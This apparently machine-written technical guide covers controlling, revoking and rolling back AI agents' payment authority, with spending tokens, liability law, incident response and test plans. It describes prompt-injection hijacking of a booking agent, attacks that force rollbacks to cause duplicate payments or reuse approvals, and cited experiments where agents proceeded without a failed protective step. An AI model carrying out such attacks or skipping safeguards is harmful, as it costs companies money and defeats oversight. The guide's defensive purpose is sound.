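| Expiry | Required end time | Validity window | Set when the agent's company creates the token | Set in the signed payment |
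| Reuse | Optional recurrence, such as weekly | Recurrence constraint | Ends when charges reach the maximum | Each signed payment works once |
| Revocation | Cancel request | The card issuer can block the card | At any time | Before settlement, if the stablecoin supports it |

Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes a pilot service in which the agent registers the customer's instruction, then retrieves card credentials for a named merchant and amount. Agents must also register with Visa so that it can check their signatures when they retrieve credentials. The spending limit is called a "decline threshold", which doesn't make clear whether it applies to each payment or to the total. A company should test this with two payments that exceed the limit only when added together. A separate request can raise the limit, and the model should not be able to make that request.

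Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, which specifies a chain of signed credentials much like AP2's, is at an earlier stage, as a version 0.1 draft. A separate draft on the IETF's document site lists VI's payment constraints, including budgets and recurrence. Mastercard also says merchants can use purchase data, including transaction limits and validity windows, in disputes.

Stripe's limit is the clearest. A shared payment token lets one seller charge a payment method without seeing the card number. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* includes a field for the amount the seller has captured so far, and Stripe deactivates the token when that amount reaches the maximum. A test version of Stripe's software library adds an interval after which the limit resets, so with a monthly interval a €400 cap would allow €400 every month. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*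 explains that the agent's side sets the maximum, so the runtime, not the model, should create the token. Charges on three tokens capped at €420, €380 and €150 can't exceed €950 in total, but those caps don't prevent a fourth token from raising the total.

x402 has no budget across payments. Dogru (2026), in *Cedulon*, argues that neither x402 nor AP2 by itself provides a policy check that refuses payment by default. A simple way to cap spending with x402 is to put only €1,000 worth of stablecoins in the agent's wallet. The blockchain then acts as the central ledger, since it rejects a transfer that exceeds the balance. The company must also switch off automatic top-ups.

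Ordinary business cards can already do something similar. Visa's controls for business payments can set a maximum amount and a maximum number of card authorisations over a date range. A virtual card with a €1,000 limit for the trip would cover all three sellers, even if none of them supports mandates. This is the most practical choice for most companies today, though the limit on the number of authorisations should allow for a separate hotel deposit.

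The card industry is working on shared records for instructions that cover several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a draft from EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards. In its example, a consumer lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases fit, but a fourth takes the total over the limit, even though the card is valid and the shop did nothing wrong. The draft would let payment companies register and look up the consumer's instructions, providing the shared state that separate mandates lack.

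### What a mandate proves in a dispute

If the employee claims that the agent booked the wrong room, the mandates and receipts show which constraints somebody approved, what the hotel offered, which key accepted the offer, and whether the hotel and processor accepted the mandates. Because of the hashes, neither side can later replace the €380 offer with a different one without detection.

How well a signed mandate proves the employee's consent depends on who signed it. AP2 allows the signature to come from the employee's own digital credential or from the company that provides the agent. The provider's signature proves only that the provider vouches for the employee's approval, so the mandate would still verify if the provider's screen had shown the employee the wrong price.

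A valid mandate also doesn't prove that the agent chose well or that the hotel delivered the room. If a planted instruction led the agent to book an overpriced room within the limits, every signature would still be valid. If the agent booked the wrong week, the outcome of a dispute would depend on whether the checkout mandate specified the dates. A mandate that covered only "one room at this hotel" would support the hotel's case.

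AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a protocol meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks settle liability. The protocol doesn't determine who pays, and version 0.2 leaves dispute procedures and record-keeping to others. The company should therefore keep its own copies of the mandates, the receipts and what the approval screen displayed, at least until the last chargeback deadline.

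### Who bears the loss

In the US and the EU, how the law treats a payment depends mostly on whether the account holder authorized it, not on whether the purchase was a good one. The main rules predate AI agents and don't mention them, so applying the rules to an agent takes some inference.

In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone without actual authority initiated it and the consumer received no benefit. A transfer by someone the consumer gave the card or login to doesn't qualify unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer has permission. For credit cards, federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorized. If a consumer gives an agent a card and it books the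 wrong hotel, the consumer would probably bear the loss unless the hotel's terms allow a refund.

Companies have less protection. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, and a company with ten or more employee cards can agree with the issuer to accept more than $50 of liability for unauthorized use. US contract law also gives buyers no easy way to cancel an agent's purchase. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent made it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's automated system, but it has no matching rule for mistakes by the buyer's own agent.

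In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks to refund unauthorized payments. A consumer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if the consumer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. An authorized payment for the wrong hotel doesn't qualify for this refund. The payer can get a refund for some authorized payments that the merchant initiates, if the payer didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. That might help with an inflated hotel bill but not with a booking for the wrong week.

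PSD2 also requires the bank to prove that it authenticated a disputed payment, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent. A signed mandate would be stronger evidence, though a court could still consider what the employee approved. Businesses can agree with their bank to waive several of these protections. The EU institutions provisionally agreed on a replacement for PSD2 in November 2025, but the existing rules apply until the new ones take effect.

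EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, which would help if an agent bought the wrong shoes. The right wouldn't cover this trip because the buyer is a company, and even for consumers it excludes most passenger transport, as well as hotel stays and car rentals on specific dates.

If an attacker steals an agent's key and signs a payment elsewhere, the company has a good argument that it never authorized the payment. That is harder to argue if the attacker uses prompt injection to make the real agent sign, because the records look the same as for an honest purchase. Visa says its passkey service, which authenticates cardholders on their own devices, can make a payment eligible for a liability shift. Such a shift normally moves fraud losses from the merchant to the card issuer, so it wouldn't settle a complaint about the agent's choice.

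Whether the company can recover the money from the agent's supplier depends largely on their contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, not purely financial losses. It applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Before giving the agent a card, the company should get written terms from the card issuer and the agent's supplier on who pays for a wrong purchase within the mandate.

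## Revoking access, reversing its effects and rehearsing both

The loss keeps growing until the company stops the agent, and some of the money can be recovered only before the cancellation deadlines pass. Suppose an attacker hijacks the hotel agent at 10:13 with text on a hotel's page, and the agent starts booking rooms nobody asked for. The company has to revoke the agent's token so that it can't book more rooms, and also cancel the rooms it has already booked, because revoking the token doesn't cancel them. *Revoco*, an open-source toolkit for undoing agents' actions, therefore does both with one command, which revokes a grant of authority and everything delegated from it, then reverses the actions taken under that grant, newest first.

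### The response in order

1. Stop new calls. The enforcement point refuses everything from the hotel agent, and the relay stops sending messages from the outbox.
2. Revoke the agent's token and every token derived from it, and block any card it could charge.
3. Settle the calls in flight by asking each service what happened to them.
4. List every effect of the revoked tokens.
5. Reverse those effects, starting with the ones nothing else depends on.
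6. Compare the result with the hotels' bookings, the card statement and the mail server's records.

The company can act on a weak suspicion because suspending an agent is easy to reverse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists leaked credentials, abnormal call patterns and detected injections among the reasons to revoke access. It also keeps "suspended" separate from "retired", so that revoking an agent's access doesn't delete its audit records.

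Revoking the first token may not be enough, because it may already have created another token, started a scheduled job, or authorized a transaction that won't check the token again before it commits (*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, 2026). A workflow engine could be set to retry one of the attacker's bookings in an hour. The company should treat each of these as open until there is confirmation that it has stopped.

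Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the token draft but outlines how it could work. An enforcement point would refuse a revoked token and its descendants, while the agent's unrelated tokens stayed valid. This works for a token issued by mistake. After a suspected hijacking, the company should revoke the agent's other tokens too, because an attacker who controls the agent can use any token it holds.

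*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revocation also doesn't cancel a request that a service has already received. After revocation, the runtime shouldn't resend the stored call with its idempotency key, though it can do so after an ordinary timeout. If the hotel never received the attacker's request, resending it would make the booking. The runtime should only look up the outcome, and keep the money reserved until the outcome is known.

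The log has to record which token authorized each call so that an operator can list effects by token. Some of those calls may be legitimate, such as a booking made before the hijacking, so a person should review the list if cancelling costs money. Using separate tokens for the flight and the hotel keeps the list short and avoids a needless €60 cancellation fee.

Other agents may have acted on the bad bookings. If one of them booked a taxi to the wrong hotel, the runtime should cancel the taxi before the room. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures how complete a rollback is against all the descendants investigators discover, not just the first item someone reported. Descendants include summaries and saved memories. If the planted text remains in one of these, it could hijack the agent again after a restart.

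The last step catches problems that the company's log can't show. If a thief uses a stolen card number from another computer, the charge appears on the card statement but not in the log. The statement also shows whether a hotel that confirmed a cancellation has paid the refund.

### How long a stolen token keeps working

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) calculates the maximum number of unauthorized calls after a revocation begins. If the company waits for the token to expire, the maximum is the call rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. If the server pushes the revocation out immediately, it is the call rate multiplied by the network delay. The same reasoning gives these figures for an attacker who makes five calls a second:

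| Method | If nobody notices the theft | After revocation | Further calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute expiry only | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| One-hour token, with a revocation list that verifiers fetch every minute | Up to an hour | Up to a minute | 300 |
| One-hour token, with an online check before every call and a delay of 0.2 seconds | Up to an hour | 0.2 seconds | 1 |

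Another option is to make the agent renew its token after *n* calls, which limits further calls to *n* no matter how fast the agent works. Several agents with separate allowances can still exceed *n* in total.

If nobody notices that a token has been stolen, only a short expiry limits the damage. A short expiry does little against a hijacked agent that keeps receiving new tokens, so the coordinator must also stop issuing them. For payments, the company should combine five-minute tokens with an online revocation check. A central ledger can run this check in the same database transaction that reserves the money, so it needs no extra request.

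A system has to check an agent's authority when the call runs. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) scripted 112 operations in which the agent's authority lapsed, changed or became impossible to check between planning and execution. A system that relied on the authority from the start of the session refused none of them. When the same system checked again before each sensitive operation, it refused all 112 and still completed every legitimate recovery. The test used a local payment ledger, so it doesn't show how quickly a revocation would reach many servers.

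### A credential that can only reverse recorded actions

These checks complicate rollback because they would also refuse a cancellation sent with the revoked token. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* treats permission to act as including permission to compensate, so the company may cancel the room, but this rule doesn't specify which credential it should use. The hotel agent's own authority would apparently fail, because the architecture removes expired permissions before it checks a call.

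The best way to perform the rollback is with a separate recovery credential that can reverse only actions in the log. Keeping the agent's token valid until the rollback finishes would give the attacker more time. An administrator's credential would work, but it would be a more valuable target than the token the company has just revoked.

The log already holds the hotel's booking reference. Before each action runs, the runtime should also record how to reverse it, as *Revoco* does, because some information is unavailable afterwards. For example, if an agent overwrites a supplier's bank details, the system may not keep a readable copy of the old ones. When a rollback starts, a recovery program requests a token for one log entry. This program is ordinary code that runs under its own account, and its key is stored where the agent can't read it.

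| Field | Recovery token for the €380 room |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Cancel a booking |
| Booking | The reference in the log |
| Refund | To the card that paid |
| Maximum fee | €0; a person must approve anything higher |
| Uses | One, with retries under the same idempotency key |
| Expiry | The free-cancellation deadline |

The company can issue this token days after the agent's five-minute token has expired. This later token can't be used to make a new booking, so replacing the cancelled room requires fresh approval. If the hotel offers only one key for both booking and cancelling, the company can keep that key behind its own enforcement point, which accepts the narrower token. The agent must not be able to edit the log, or an attacker who takes over the agent could add someone else's booking and have the recovery program cancel it.

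Some reversals need a person's approval even when they are free. If an administrator deleted an account because an attacker was using it, restoring the account would give the attacker access again. *Revoco* therefore requires a person to confirm every restoration of an identity, and recommends disabling suspicious accounts instead of deleting them.

### How attackers can abuse recovery

An attacker can force a rollback to get paid twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent's software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. In a simulation, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, compared with none in ten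 runs without a restore.

Settling unfinished log entries wouldn't prevent this, because the first transfer had finished. After a restore, the runtime has to compare new calls with both completed and unfinished ones. Zheng and colleagues propose having a language model make the comparison, but they did not build the system. They acknowledge that an attacker might fool the model, so exact rules are safer for payments.

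A rollback can also bring back authority that someone has already used. In another of their examples, an employee gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to just after the approval and has it delete a different customer's data. A server that checked only the approval's signature accepted both attempts to reuse it, while one that kept a list of used approvals refused every attempt.

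A rollback must not erase that list or the list of revoked tokens. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores credentials, in which a single-use token reappeared in a restored database and nobody could revoke it. A company that restores its authorization server from a backup should reapply every revocation made since the backup before the server accepts calls. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) studies the broader question of which security-relevant facts remain valid after an agent resumes from a checkpoint.

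An attacker could also try to send a refund to a different account, but the recovery token prevents this by naming the original card. The attacker could still keep the purchase after the refund. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that a refund changes the status of the sale but not the delivery or the authority that came with it. If a hijacked agent buys an access key for a cloud service, the key may still work after the refund. The company should treat the key as live until the service confirms that it has been cancelled.

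A false alarm can do damage too. Someone who wants to disrupt the trip could provoke a rollback the evening before, when the hotel is full and the employee can't rebook. The company can stop calls and revoke tokens automatically, but a person should approve any cancellation that costs money or gives up something scarce.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) warns that easy recovery may tempt developers to let agents guess more often. It proposes that every rollback permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused the failure. A permanent record is a good idea, but an automatic penalty would let an attacker disable an honest agent by forcing rollbacks. Having a person investigate repeated rollbacks involving the same tool or supplier would be better.

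### What a hijacked hotel agent costs

The loss from a hijacking is

loss = payments − refunds + cancellation fees

Suppose the hijacked agent makes its first booking at 10:13 and another every 90 seconds until the company stops it at 10:42. With an unrestricted company card, it books 20 rooms at €900 each. The hotel token from earlier expires at 10:17 and allows up to €400 per booking, so the agent can make at most three bookings, or one if the enforcement point also counts bookings. Each hotel honours its cancellation terms, and refundable rooms can be cancelled without a fee.

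| Agent's authority | Payments | Loss if refundable | Loss if non-refundable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted company card | 20 × €900 = €18,000 | €0 | €18,000 |
| €400 token, no limit on bookings | 3 × €400 = €1,200 | €0 | €1,200 |
| €400 token, one booking | €400 | €0 | €400 |

The zeros in the table depend on the company cancelling every room before its deadline. If it only blocks the card, the refundable rooms also cost €18,000. If two of the 20 cancellations fail, it loses €1,800. The table also understates the risk from the card, because the attacker could have the agent buy gift cards instead of hotel rooms.

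Even the €400 loss affects the rest of the trip. The flight and the unwanted room have used €820 of the €1,000 budget, leaving €180 for a €380 room and a €150 car. If the unwanted room is non-refundable, the company must add €350 or abandon the trip. Abandoning it would lose €460, made up of €400 for the room and €60 to cancel the flight. If the room is refundable, the company needs the extra €350 only until the refund arrives.

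The half-hour delay matters most for payments that nobody can reverse. In one of *Revoco*'s simulated attacks, an alarm for bursts of irreversible actions went off only after four of six wire transfers had gone through. A cap on the total irreversible risk let through one or two transfers, depending on the setting. The developer wrote the scenario, but any alarm that waits for a pattern will let some actions through first.

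### The test plan

Published research offers little evidence that such a response works. The survey *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works, of which 27 include some form of rollback, all from 2025 or later. None of the 27 reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required, and no benchmark scored rollback after authority had lapsed.

The figure of 27 is an estimate. When two people classified a sample of the works, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that at least one of them had marked as offering rollback. The 27 also include works on restoring an agent's memory and compensating for half-finished tasks, so fewer may deal with undoing outside effects such as payments. Still, 269 works cover the retrieval of stored information, and classification errors can't explain a gap that large.

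The survey covers work up to June 2026. Ma and colleagues have since tested agents whose authority had lapsed, but those agents were finishing tasks by another route, not reversing them with a separate credential. The company therefore has to test such reversals itself, using suppliers' test systems where they exist and cheap refundable bookings otherwise.

| Test | What the tester does | Required result |
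|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | Drops a reply, crashes the runtime before and after each call, and makes a hotel refuse a cancellation | One booking and at most one refund; unknown outcomes stay reserved |
| Failed safeguards | Switches off the ledger, the approval service and the revocation check in turn | No payment goes through |
| Revocation during work | Revokes the coordinator's token while other agents are booking | Derived tokens and scheduled jobs stop |
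| Expired token during rollback | Lets the hotel token expire, then makes the car booking fail | The recovery credential cancels the room; the agent's token can't |
| Attempted widening | Derives tokens with higher limits, more tools or later expiry | The enforcement point refuses them all |
| Abuse of recovery | Requests a refund to another card, cancels an unrecorded booking, and reuses an approval after a restore | The enforcement point refuses them all |
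| Restoration drill | Changes a disposable record, reverses the change and compares the two states | The states match, apart from any stated residue |

For the widening test, Niyikiza requires developers to try every combination of parent and child limit types and reject any that the draft doesn't explicitly permit. With nine types, that makes 81 combinations.

Failed safeguards need as much testing as failed bookings. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave seven models tasks that required a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it. When the researchers made the protective service fail, agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. When the researchers placed faults at random, agents did so in 9 of 247. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so a test that scored only completion would have missed the problem.

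In a later experiment, an enforcement point that required proof of the protective step prevented every such violation. However, only blocking calls also stopped legitimate work. While the service was failing, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the enforcement point only refused calls, and 21 of 33 when it also suggested a permitted alternative. The tester should therefore record completed tasks as well as violations.

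Restoration drills can expose reversal plans that are written down but don't work, which *Revoco* calls phantom rollbacks. Its developer imported tasks recorded by other researchers and found that two plans used the wrong argument names and could never have run. The toolkit covers 91 operations on eight kinds of system, but the developer has tested only the plans for local files and code against real systems. Anyone who copies the other plans should drill them before use and after each supplier upgrade. For the hotel tool, a tester could book and cancel a refundable room every month and check that the refund reaches the card.

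| Figure to record | Result that should block deployment |
|---|---|
| Payments approved after revocation | Any |
| Widened tokens or reused approvals accepted | Any |
| Duplicate payments or refunds | Any |
| Actions the recovery credential can take outside the log | Any |
| Effects reversed, as a share of those in outside records | Any effect that the runtime reports as reversed but an outside record shows still standing |
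| Time from alarm to last cancellation | Longer than the shortest cancellation window the company relies on |
| Loss in the hijacking test, with non-refundable bookings | More than the company has agreed to risk on one task |
| Legitimate tasks completed, and reversals a person had to finish | None automatically, but the company should set a minimum for completed tasks |

Tests can miss rare failures. If 300 randomly timed faults cause no duplicate payments, the true rate could still be about 1% of faults (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The company should therefore keep the spending cap after the tests pass, and repeat the tests when it changes the model, the tools or the permissions.
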